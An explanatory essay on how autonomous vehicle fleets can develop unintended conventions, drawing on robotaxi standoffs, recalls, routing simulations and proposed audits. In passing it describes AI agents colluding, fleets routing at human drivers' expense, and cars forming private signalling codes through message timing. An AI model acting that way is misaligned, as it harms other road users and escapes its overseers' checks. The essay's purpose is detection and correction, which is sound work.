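Public records of encounters between fleets and unfamiliar drivers on public roads are sparse. In the October 2026 standoff in Austin, a Waymo and a Zoox robotaxi met head-on in a narrow street with parked cars along both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab was also involved. According to the person who filmed them, as relayed by 凤凰网, the Waymo kept edging forward and did not give way, while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up to make room and moved forward again without clearing the street. Herger, who posted the video, mentions earlier "duels" between two robotaxis. Neither account quotes any of the companies or explains how the standoff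 ended.

If one car pushes forward and another backs up, they should be able to pass. Perhaps the Cybercab had nowhere to back into, or the Zoox blocked the space that the other two needed. Or the Waymo may have paused each time the Cybercab moved, and the Cybercab's software may have treated the pause as a signal to go, so that both started forward again. Only this last explanation involves the cars interpreting the same movement differently.

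Parked cars alone can also cause trouble. In one of NOMAD's failures, a simulated car facing a row of parked vehicles was so cautious that it ran out of time. The maps didn't mark kerbside parking, so the policy had rarely practised with it.

*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on photos and posts by Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab, for its account of the November case. Dowling wrote that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, just as a second Waymo came up behind. The Cybercab's screen still showed "Arriving soon". The article includes no statement from Waymo or Tesla and no information on how long the cars were stuck.

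If Dowling's account is right, this standoff started with one car's mistake rather than a clash of conventions, since both companies' cars are supposed to keep to the right. But ending it was a coordination problem. The Cybercab couldn't reverse until the Waymo behind it moved, so the simplest solution was for the Waymo in the wrong lane to back out. A human driver in that Waymo's position would probably have realised that everyone was waiting for them.

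In an earlier encounter in Austin, a Tesla robotaxi and a Waymo met at a narrow opening, and the Tesla gave way after five minutes, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. Many viewers guessed that a remote operator had stepped in. If so, a person decided the outcome, and the encounter is not evidence of how either company's software yields.

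### What a video can show

A video can show where the cars were, how they moved, how long each one waited and whether an employee turned up. It can also rule out some explanations. For example, if a car stayed put despite having clear space behind it, lack of room was not the reason.

A camera usually can't record the cause. A car may have stopped because its software predicted that the other car would go, because it misjudged the width of the gap, because its designers restricted reversing, or because it had requested remote help and was waiting for an answer. To distinguish these causes, investigators would need the car's logs, including its planned path, its predictions for the other vehicles and any messages from remote staff. They could then rerun the scene in a simulator with a human driving the other car. If the robotaxi still got stuck, the other company's conventions would be an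 unlikely cause.

### Standoffs within one fleet

Cars from a single fleet also get stuck with each other, so different software can't be the whole explanation. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video in which two of the cars appear to have touched and a third, coming the other way, had stopped. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* adds that the cars sat with their hazard lights flashing while residents couldn't leave their driveways, and that Waymo called it a learning opportunity. The street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*.

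An expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* suggested that each car acts independently to stay safe, which causes confusion when they are close together. This resembles the example of identical cars on the narrow street, where each one waits for the other. But if two of the cars had touched, they may have stopped because of the contact, as a car should after a collision, and the third may have been blocked.

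California Insider also describes two incidents from 2024. In November, two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van in San Francisco. A third, apparently trying to pass the van from the other direction, had stopped facing them, with a fourth behind it. This resembles the narrow-street problem, with a van in place of the parked cars. In April, six Waymos stalled at traffic cones by a motorway on-ramp, and human drivers got out and moved the cones to get past. The six cars probably all got stuck because they ran the same software and met the same obstacle; there was no conflict over priority.

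The cause is best documented in a case from August 2024, when Waymos manoeuvring in a San Francisco parking lot kept neighbours awake by honking at each other. Waymo explained that it had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, to prevent low-speed collisions. The feature worked well in the city, but the company hadn't expected it to be triggered so often in its own lots, and it updated the software. Engineers had written the rule with other traffic in mind. When many cars in one lot followed it, each parking manoeuvre could set off a horn that was of little use to anyone.

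### Are mixed encounters worse?

Testing whether different conventions cause standoffs would require comparing how often cars get stuck per encounter within a fleet and between fleets. No company has published such figures, and counting news stories is a poor substitute because people are more likely to film and share a standoff between rival brands than one between two identical cars.

Fleet sizes also affect how many standoffs to expect. Suppose 250 cars from one company and 50 from another share a district and meet at random. There are 31,125 possible pairs within the larger fleet and 12,500 between the fleets. If every pair were equally likely to get stuck, standoffs within the larger fleet would be about two and a half times as common as standoffs between the fleets. Equal numbers of each would therefore suggest that cars from different fleets are more likely to get stuck when they meet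 than two cars from the larger fleet.

Mixed encounters are becoming more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla's robotaxi service had more than 1,000 registered vehicles in Texas by late October 2026. The number of possible pairs of vehicles from two fleets is the product of the fleets' sizes, so it quadruples if both fleets in a district double.

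## How can machine norms depart from what designers intended, and whom would that harm?

A standoff is easy to notice because the cars stop. A habit that keeps traffic moving can also do harm, and it may take people much longer to notice. Norm drift is the movement of a population's actual conventions away from what its designers intended, and it can cause harm in several ways:

- Cars settle a question that their designers left open, and the answer conflicts with what other road users expect.
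- Cars settle on a habit that serves the fleet at the expense of human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians.
- Cars keep to a poor convention because any car that changed alone would do worse.

Many cars can also fail together without any convention, because they share a flaw. On video, this can look like a norm.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue more broadly that AI systems that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and that developers mostly test them alone. They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions; conflict, in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting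 each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that hurt others. If so, fleets that gain at other people's expense are a more lasting worry than fleets that block streets through miscoordination.

### Questions the designers left open

A reward or a set of tests covers only part of what designers want. For the rest, training can settle on any habit that scores well. The evidence comes from simulation. The Tartu cars learned to avoid crashes but did not learn which car had priority. Lerer and Peysakhovich's cars filled a similar gap with an arbitrary rule, keeping left in some runs and right in others.

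A rule that is safe within a fleet can be dangerous to people outside it. Suppose a fleet's cars learn to pull out of side roads when an approaching car is at least 30 metres away. An approaching fleet car travelling at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 24 metres, but a human driver who brakes equally hard after a 1.5-second reaction needs about 40 metres. Encounters between the fleet's own cars would look safe in the logs, while a human driver who expected priority on the main road might hit the car that pulled out. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has tested this case.

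Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when two cars follow opposite rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. A separate model described each scene to them. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers chose the two conventions because they conflict, so the result measures how much a mismatch can impair coordination, not how often one would arise. Such a failure would harm the patient in the ambulance, who has no part in either fleet.

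### When the fleet gains and others lose

The best evidence on fleets that benefit at other people's expense comes from simulations of route choice. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, modelled 1,000 drivers who choose each day between a short road with little capacity (A) and a longer one with more (B). If *q* is the number of cars on a road, the travel times in minutes are

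*t*_A = 5 × (1 + (*q*_A/500)²)

*t*_B = 15 × (1 + (*q*_B/800)²)

Human drivers learn from their own trips but also have personal preferences, so some keep taking B when A is faster. Suppose 670 take A, where the trip lasts 14.0 minutes, while the trip on B lasts 17.6. Now an operator replaces 100 typical drivers, 67 on A and 33 on B, with self-driving cars and sends them all along A. Trips on A lengthen to 14.9 minutes and trips on B shorten to 17.1. The average trip for those 100 travellers falls from 15.2 minutes to 14.9, while the average for everyone else rises from 15.2 to 15.6.

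That is the position before anyone adapts. In the simulations, human drivers still ended up worse off after adapting than before the fleet arrived when the fleet was small and tried to minimise its own total travel time. Once the fleet made up more than about a quarter of the traffic, both groups gained. A large fleet is delayed by the congestion its own cars cause, so its operator sends some of them by a slower route, which frees space on the fast road. Human drivers then gain more than the fleet does.

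Jamróz and colleagues assumed that the operator could predict human choices perfectly, which no real operator can do. They also let drivers switch in and out of the fleet. Under these conditions, strategies that deliberately slowed human drivers tended to win the operator the largest share of the traffic. A company that trained its routing software to increase ridership might end up with such a strategy without intending to, though this is conjecture.

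### Does a shared reward make it worse?

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, replaced 377 of 1,200 simulated drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör with cars that learned their routes by reinforcement learning. Each car trained its own network, and the researchers varied the reward:

| What each fleet car tried to do | Change in fleet travel times | Change in human travel times |
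|---|---|---|
| Minimise its own time | −4.57% | +0.70% |
| Minimise its own time and the fleet's average | −4.28% | +0.71% |
| Minimise its own time and everyone's average | −4.21% | +0.66% |
| Minimise everyone's average | +23.06% | −0.27% |
| Maximise human drivers' average | +36.29% | +5.43% |

Sharing a reward across the fleet made almost no difference to human drivers. With or without it, the cars crowded onto the best routes, and some people moved to slower ones. So a fleet can make people's trips slower even when its cars don't act as a team.

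The fourth row departs more clearly from what designers would intend, because cars rewarded for reducing everyone's travel time increased it by 7% overall. A likely reason is credit assignment, which Hammond and colleagues list as a cause of miscoordination. When many agents learn at once, it is hard for each to learn which results its own actions caused. Here, one car's choice of route barely changes the average travel time over hundreds of trips.

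Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, isolated each car's contribution instead. They ran each simulated day again without the car and measured how much time everyone else saved. This total, *m*, is the car's marginal cost. With *e* for the car's own travel time, its reward was

*r* = −*e* − *βm*

If a car delays others by a total of 60 seconds and *β* is 0.1, the reward falls as much as if the car's own trip had taken six seconds longer.

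On a street network from the German city of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles, 40% of them in the fleet, selfish routing lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.7% and shortened the fleet's by 3.7%. Setting *β* to 0.1 cut the human drivers' loss to 1.1% without reducing the fleet's gain. Doubling *β* helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and reduced the fleet's gain by 1.3 points. The human drivers in this study stopped adapting once the fleet arrived, which may exaggerate their losses. However, those in Csömör kept adapting and still lost a little.

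These harms are small on average, since an extra 1.7% adds about 20 seconds to a 20-minute trip. In Csömör, though, some human drivers' trips got longer while others stayed the same or got shorter. A pattern of routes is only loosely a convention, because each car responds mainly to congestion rather than to an expectation about who will yield.

None of the three studies includes cyclists or pedestrians, so what can be said about them is mostly conjecture. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, points out that the idea of a "jaywalker" appeared only after cars had changed what streets were for, and expects self-driving cars to change roads again in ways nobody can fully foresee. For example, if a fleet's cars habitually passed close behind people on crosswalks, pedestrians might start to hang back. Later logs would show pedestrians waiting, and the habit would look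 harmless.

### A fleet that made room

Self-interested cars can also help the drivers around them. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained self-driving cars to choose lanes on a simulated one-kilometre, three-lane ring road shared with human-driven cars. The reward was the car's own speed minus a penalty for each lane change, and it did not include other drivers or overall traffic flow. The researchers tested four traffic densities, with self-driving cars making up 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles.

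The self-driving cars changed lanes less often than cars following the simulator's standard rules. In one typical run, they drove in close groups in the middle and left lanes, while more of the human-driven cars moved to the right. This sorting is another example of behavior that no one programmed, but this time the result was good. The road's maximum flow rose by 90 to 130 vehicles per hour in each lane, and Chen and colleagues estimate that human drivers received about 65% of the benefit.

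That percentage comes from fitting a theoretical bargaining model to the results, so it is less precise than it looks. The test of success was also lenient. Both groups were supposed to travel at least as fast as they had under the standard rules, but this held in every scenario only if speeds up to 4% lower counted as a pass. For human-driven cars alone, an allowance of 1% was enough. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that human drivers lost almost no speed than to the claim that everyone gained in every scenario. *Emergence of Collective Rationality in Mixed Autonomous Driving Systems*, a short account of similar experiments, calls the finding "initial evidence".

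Human drivers lost in Csömör and Ingolstadt but not on the ring road. The main reason is probably that the fleets gained in different ways. In the route studies, the fleet's cars took up as much road as anyone else's and gained by claiming more of the fast routes. For the ring road, Chen and colleagues assumed that a self-driving car follows another at a gap of one second, while human drivers leave 1.5 seconds. Self-driving cars travelling together therefore free up road space, and drivers outside the group can use some of it. The penalty for changing lanes may have helped too, since each change disturbs the traffic behind. A fleet without short gaps or that penalty might be worse for other drivers. Chen and colleagues also assumed that all the self-driving cars belonged to one company and that the human-driven ones followed fixed rules.

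### Conventions that nobody can afford to leave first

A population can get stuck with a convention that is worse for everyone. In Young's model, cars settled on waiting for long gaps before merging, which was the risk-dominant convention. Cars scored 4 each if they all zipped together and 3 if they all waited, but a car that zipped among waiters scored 0.

Suppose everyone waits, and one company's cars make up a share *s* of the vehicles that any car meets. If the company switches its whole fleet to zipping, its cars' average score changes from 3 to 4*s*. The company gains immediately only if *s* is above 75%. Between 60% and 75%, it loses a little at first, but other drivers then do better by zipping too, and once they all switch, everyone scores 4. Below 60%, the others have no reason to follow, and the company loses for as long as its cars keep zipping.

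If a fleet's cars mostly meet each other, the company can end a bad convention with one update. But robotaxis on ordinary streets mostly meet human drivers, whose behavior no company can update, so a bad convention could last there. It would harm everyone who merges, including the fleet's own passengers.

No one has documented a robotaxi fleet stuck with an arbitrary convention, though simulated language-model agents do keep arbitrary names until a large enough committed minority overturns them. Psarou and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a car loses by being considerate before others are. When only the 10% of fleet cars with the most influence on traffic received the considerate reward, their trips became 0.18% longer than before the fleet arrived, while those of the other fleet cars became 4.21% shorter. When the 10% were picked at random, trips became 3.45% shorter for the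 considerate cars and 3.78% shorter for the others, a difference well within the variation between runs. Much of the larger gap in the first case may therefore reflect which trips the influential cars were making.

A single coordinated switch could fix the merging problem, because once every car merges in turn, none gains by going back to waiting. Even if every car routed considerately, though, each might still save time by switching to its own fastest route, so considerate routing would need continuing enforcement or a reward that every company kept in place.

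### One flaw, many cars

Identical cars can fail together without predicting each other's behaviour. A simple test for telling such a failure from a convention is whether a car would do the same if it were the only one of its kind on the street. If it would still stop behind a parked van, it isn't following a convention, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what other cars do.

Roads provide much better evidence of this than of norm drift. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a driver's video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently double-parked, and Herger's explanation is that the cars would not cross a double solid line to pass it. That explanation is plausible, but it is one blogger's interpretation of a video. The queue also isn't evidence of 23 separate failures, because most of the cars may have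 been waiting for the one in front.

Other cases have less in common than their headlines suggest. In July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Several more stalled that November when the city's streets flooded, by up to three feet in places (Slashdot, 2026, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*). Traffic jams and floods can strand human drivers too, so these incidents involve a shared hazard as well as shared software. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman stuck for 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a junction. Because only two cars were involved, one may have failed and blocked the other.

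A recall is stronger evidence of a common flaw. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems handling closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The remedy was a software update. More such flaws are likely to surface, because *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company's cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as it expands.

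A shared flaw changes how harm is distributed even when the average stays the same. If 4,000 cars are each stuck for one hour in every thousand and they fail independently, about four are stuck at any moment, which barely affects a city's traffic. If a shared flaw makes them all fail at the same time, all 4,000 are stuck together for a total of nearly nine hours a year, and none is stuck the rest of the time. Much of the harm during those hours falls on ambulances, buses and other drivers.

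Running several different versions of the software would make it less likely that every car fails at once, but more likely that two cars follow incompatible conventions.

### The sceptics' case

Machine norms probably pose little danger at present. Companies train, test and release each driving policy centrally, so cars don't pick up habits from each other on the street, and the operator can withdraw a bad release. Separate safety checks stop a car from carrying out many dangerous plans, whatever its policy has learned. Rival fleets seldom exchange messages, so they have little chance to develop a private language or collude. Policies also learn partly from human driving, which pulls them towards habits that people already expect.

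Releasing software centrally prevents a norm from spreading car to car overnight, but a norm can still form in self-play or build up as each release learns from the logs of the last. The central release then delivers that norm to every car. In the model by Jamróz and colleagues, central control makes the harm possible because the operator plans all its cars' routes together.

The protection that fixed releases provide might also not last. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that AI agents, including cars from different manufacturers, should be able to adjust their goals and develop shared rules after deployment. One such rule might start as a penalty on an agent that hoards a shared resource, then change as agents learn what others expect of them. They accept that the rules might never settle.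 Their paper is a proposal and doesn't describe any current fleet, but cars built that way would lose the protection of fixed releases.

Safety checks are most useful against norms that would cause crashes or break the law, and much less useful against habits that do harm only when added up over many trips. In the route simulations, the fleet used the same roads as everyone else, so a check on any single trip would have found nothing wrong. A physical check also wouldn't stop a car on a main road from slowing to let another out. Rules can even contribute to a blockage, if Herger is right about the double solid line. The November recall shows that flaws can get through all of a company's checks and tests.

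The lack of messages between rivals is an obstacle to private codes, but conventions can still form because cars can respond to each other's movements. The fleet cars studied by Akman and colleagues did not communicate directly either, though each could observe which routes earlier cars had taken. Without messages, mismatches are also harder to resolve. Hammond and colleagues note that agents that want the same thing can coordinate if one announces its plan and the others follow.

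Human data is probably the best of the four safeguards for everyday driving, since even 30 minutes of it brought cars trained through self-play noticeably closer to human pace and spacing. Waymo has also built a virtual human driver, called ReD, to help its cars avoid accidents (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*). But imitating individual drivers might not stop a fleet from crowding the fast routes. The fleet in Ingolstadt chose from the same routes as the people it replaced, and the harm came from how many of its cars chose each one. Human data also becomes a weaker guide as the drivers it records adapt to the fleet.

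Together, these arguments suggest that today's fleets are unlikely to suddenly adopt a norm that causes many crashes. They provide less reassurance about small harms spread over many people, and little about shared flaws, which a central software release can install in every car.

### Is there a documented case?

There appears to be no public record of a norm that a deployed fleet developed by itself. Incidents that might seem to qualify have other explanations. Engineers wrote the rule that made Waymos honk at each other in a parking lot. The queue on Brannan Street could form simply because the cars were all reluctant to pass an obstacle. In the Austin standoffs, cars failed to coordinate and showed no sign of a regular habit that each expected the other to follow. Outside driving, Hammond and colleagues' case studies include algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market, which suggests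 that commercial software can develop such habits when the incentives favour them.

Waymo's cars alone have driven more than 200 million miles without a person at the wheel, so if they had developed a norm that regularly caused crashes, someone would probably have found it by now. A harmless or mildly unfair norm could more easily go unnoticed, because people have little reason to film two cars passing each other smoothly, and a driver who loses 20 seconds can't tell that a fleet's habits are the reason.

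## How can people detect and correct norms that nobody wrote?

Few drivers would report losing 20 seconds, so finding a mildly unfair norm takes a deliberate search. Examining one car on the narrow street will not reveal the norm, because the car's rule about who goes first shows only when another car comes the other way. Even then, either rule looks faultless if both cars run the same software. In the naming game, too, tests of single agents with no history did not always reveal which letter their populations would favour.

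Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose studying the conditions under which agents meet: which agents can observe each other, who acts first, what they remember and how alike they are. An experimenter changes one condition at a time. If the group's behaviour then changes, that condition is probably part of the cause. The proposal concerns language-model agents, but a traffic simulator can vary the same conditions for cars.

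### An audit in five steps

Suppose a company intends its cars to wait at the end of a side road for traffic on the main road. An auditor with access to the software and a simulator could check whether they do:

1. State the intended rule so that a computer can score it. For example, the side-road car must not enter the junction if that would make the main-road car brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. List the rules that the cars might have learned instead, such as "the faster car goes first" or "the first to arrive goes first".
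2. Stage encounters in which these rules give different answers. If the main-road car is always faster and always arrives first, all three rules predict the same outcome.
3. Remove the cue that the intended rule depends on and rerun the encounters, as the Tartu researchers did when they hid the stop lines. If the same car still yields in nearly every encounter, the cars are probably not using the cue.
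4. Vary the partner. Run the encounters with a copy of the car, an older release, another company's car, a person driving in the simulator, and nobody at all.
5. Repeat the whole set on every new release and compare the results.

Moving a cue can be more informative than removing it. If the auditor moves the stop line to the main road, a car that relies on the line should now wait there. If the auditor removes the line, the scene may be unlike anything in the car's training, and a change in behaviour could be a response to that unfamiliarity.

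The fourth step helps to separate conventions from other problems:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The car does the same thing with nobody else there | A flaw or habit of that car's software |
| Copies get along, but other companies' cars and people have trouble | A convention that only this fleet follows |
| All the automated cars get along, but people have trouble | A convention among machines, or gaps too short for human reactions |
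| Even copies have trouble | No working rule |

A fault in Waymo's cars shows why the fifth step matters. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars had started driving past stopped school buses. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up buses. In August 2025, a new release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. An engineer who inspected only the bus feature would have found no change, but staging the same encounter with the old and new releases could have exposed the difference.

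The auditor should also compare the simulated results with the fleet's logs, as Pierucci and colleagues recommend for any such experiment. If side-road cars wait in 95% of simulated encounters but only 80% of comparable real ones, the simulator is leaving out something important.

### How many encounters are enough?

Suppose a car breaks the intended rule with probability *p* in each encounter. The chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

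*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Breach rate | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A set of 63 conflicts, as in Tartu, would reveal a 1% breach only 47% of the time.

The encounters also have to be independent, which rules out counting reruns of the same scene as separate samples. Suppose the breach happens in every encounter at one junction in 100 and nowhere else. An auditor who stages 300 encounters at 30 randomly chosen junctions has only 30 independent samples, so the chance of finding the breach falls to 26%.

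Testing each version of the software with different partners requires many more encounters. If three companies each have two releases in service, there are six versions. Pairing every version on the main road with every version on the side road gives 36 combinations, or 10,800 encounters at 300 per combination. At five minutes per encounter, that would take 900 hours on a test track. A simulator could do it far faster, but only if rival companies let somebody run their software side by side.

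Drift is harder to detect than a breach if the auditor compares each release only with the one before. In the toy model of a fleet learning from its own logs, a habit rose from 60% to 78% in steps of at most 1.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first step, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor would need about 11,500 encounters with each release. If the auditor keeps an early release as a fixed baseline, detecting the full rise takes only about 100 encounters with each.

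### What each remedy can catch

| Remedy | Can catch or prevent | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol with few messages | Invented words and codes | Meanings carried by timing or movement |
| Recorded, readable messages | Promises that cars don't keep | Meanings that only the cars share |
| Independent check on planned paths | Many crashes and illegal manoeuvres | Safe, legal habits that are unfair or incompatible |
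| Staged release | Common faults, before every car has them | Rare faults, and habits that need updated cars to meet |
| Right-of-way rule shared by all operators | Standoffs between fleets | Software flaws, and conflicts with people who don't know the rule |

Even if cars can send only a short list of messages, they can develop a private code by varying when they send them. A car that can send either of two messages at any of ten distinguishable moments has 20 signals available. Designers can remove most of these extra signals by fixing when cars send messages, though this delays some messages.

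Readable records are mostly useful after something has gone wrong, when an investigator can check what a car promised against what it did.

Checks on planned paths work regardless of what the driving policy has learned, but they can leave room for conventions. PlusAI's safety layer, for example, screens several candidate paths at a time, and if going and waiting both pass, a convention can still determine which one the car chooses. For cars run by language models, an external check is probably better than an instruction. Pierucci and colleagues cite work in which telling agents not to collude could fail when collusion benefited them, while external enforcement could reduce collusion.

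Staged releases can miss conventions that form between updated cars, because those cars rarely meet at first. If 5% of a fleet has the new software and the cars mix at random, only one in 400 meetings within the fleet is between two updated cars. Observing 300 such meetings would take about 120,000 meetings in all. An operator could instead update every car in one district, but it would learn only about that district's streets.

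A staged rollout can also miss a fault or slow its repair. The software release that caused the school-bus fault dates from 20 August 2025 and was in broad use by mid-September, before the first known incident on 22 September. The fix began rolling out on 5 November and reached every car on 17 November. The last of the 12 related police citations known to Waymo came on 14 November.

A shared right-of-way rule would address standoffs like those in Austin most directly. For example, where only one car can pass and no law or sign sets who goes first, the uphill car could have priority. On flat ground, priority could go to the car heading closer to north. Each car could work out which one has priority from its own sensors and map, without a radio link. Ships already follow such a rule. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. Cars would still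 need a fallback for streets where their sensors give conflicting readings of the slope, and for cases where a third car blocks the yielding car's way back.

### The cost of fixing a rule

Writing a convention into a standard also preserves its faults. Suppose regulators required every car to wait for a long gap before merging, when taking turns would serve everyone better. A company that tried this would break the rule, so nobody could gather evidence on real roads that taking turns worked.

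Safety faults can persist in the same way. Ekenstedt's thesis corrected an earlier left-turn protocol whose permissions could expire while a stalled car was still in the junction. If every manufacturer had already built that protocol into its cars, they would all have had to switch to the corrected version at the same time, because a car using the old rule could enter a junction that was still reserved under the new one.

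An expiry date would force regulators to review a rule, and permitting limited trials would give them evidence for the review. If they change the rule, everyone needs to switch on the same date, as in Sweden, where traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right in one night in September 1967. Fleets could switch as quickly with a software update, but only for rules that human drivers don't also have to learn.

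### What the law requires

None of the main rules appears to require companies to test their cars against another company's:

| | Tests between automated vehicles | Information on fleet-wide behaviour | If two operators' cars fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | No specific requirement | Crash reports and recall filings | Each company answers for its own system, and courts divide damages under state law |
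| California | None announced | Stoppages, hard braking, system failures, collisions and mileage | Each company answers for its own cars' violations |
| UN regulation | No specific requirement | Manufacturers monitor and report on cars in service | National law decides |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No specific requirement | Government monitors general performance and reports yearly | Insurers pay injured people and can recover the money from those responsible |

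Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. They don't have to report a standoff that ends without a crash, or a habit that only slows other people down. Recalls address whole fleets, because a safety defect in shared software affects every car that runs it. But if two companies' cars collided because each expected the other to yield, both companies could argue that their software was sound, and it isn't clear which would have to issue a recall.

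California's rules are the most useful for finding norms. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now collects data on immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions, although some provisions take effect later than others (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). If the reports give exact times and places, the DMV could match reports from different companies and count the standoffs between their fleets.

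Before applying to run a commercial service, a company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. For light vehicles, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, but it could drive all those miles without encountering another company's self-driving car. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation, but two cars that wait for each other may not have broken any law.

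A UN working party approved the text of a global regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and put it forward for a final vote that June. The text calls for a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and tests on tracks and real roads. These checks assess one manufacturer's system at a time, so two systems could each pass and still follow opposite conventions.

Britain's Act makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and sets a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. They would be well placed to study a failure involving two companies' vehicles, because they could examine both companies' records. An earlier law, from 2018, makes insurers liable even when an automated vehicle only partly caused an accident, which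 helps people who are injured but not those stuck behind a standoff between vehicles. The government planned to have the newer Act's full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### How California took a fleet off its freeways

Regulators have already had to correct a behaviour that many Waymo cars shared. In 2026, the cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. This was probably a flaw rather than a convention, since entering a closed lane doesn't depend on other cars expecting it. But a regulator would use much the same powers against a harmful norm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of events up to June, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives later incident counts.

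| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into Phoenix work zones six times; the company restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; new restrictions follow the next day |
| 16–29 June | A software update reaches all 3,871 affected cars; freeway driving resumes on 25 June |
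| 1 October–9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

Waymo attributed the spring incidents to cars that failed to recognise a work zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It did not suggest that the cars had copied each other, though seven entered closed lanes on one day. An auditor could test for copying by simulating a car that approaches the cones first alone and then behind another Waymo.

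The June update improved how cars recognised work zones, changed their priorities and made them slow down when they might be in one. Incidents continued, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV concluded they were an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV changed the company's permit, which removed the whole fleet from the roads where the harm could occur. It could do this without first identifying the fault in the software. The order applied only in California, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance.

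Another incident behind the ban did involve a convention that people already had. On 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared, and a Waymo tried to get past them. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that officers blocked it with their patrol cars and had no contact with the company. Hogan recalls that his first such traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because police cars were swerving ahead of him with their lights on. The Waymo did not respond to the same signal as the officers needed it to.

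The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, and Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed that recall.

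Installing an update on every car does not show that it works. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's school-bus fix was adequate, because most of the incidents under review happened after the company had finished installing it.

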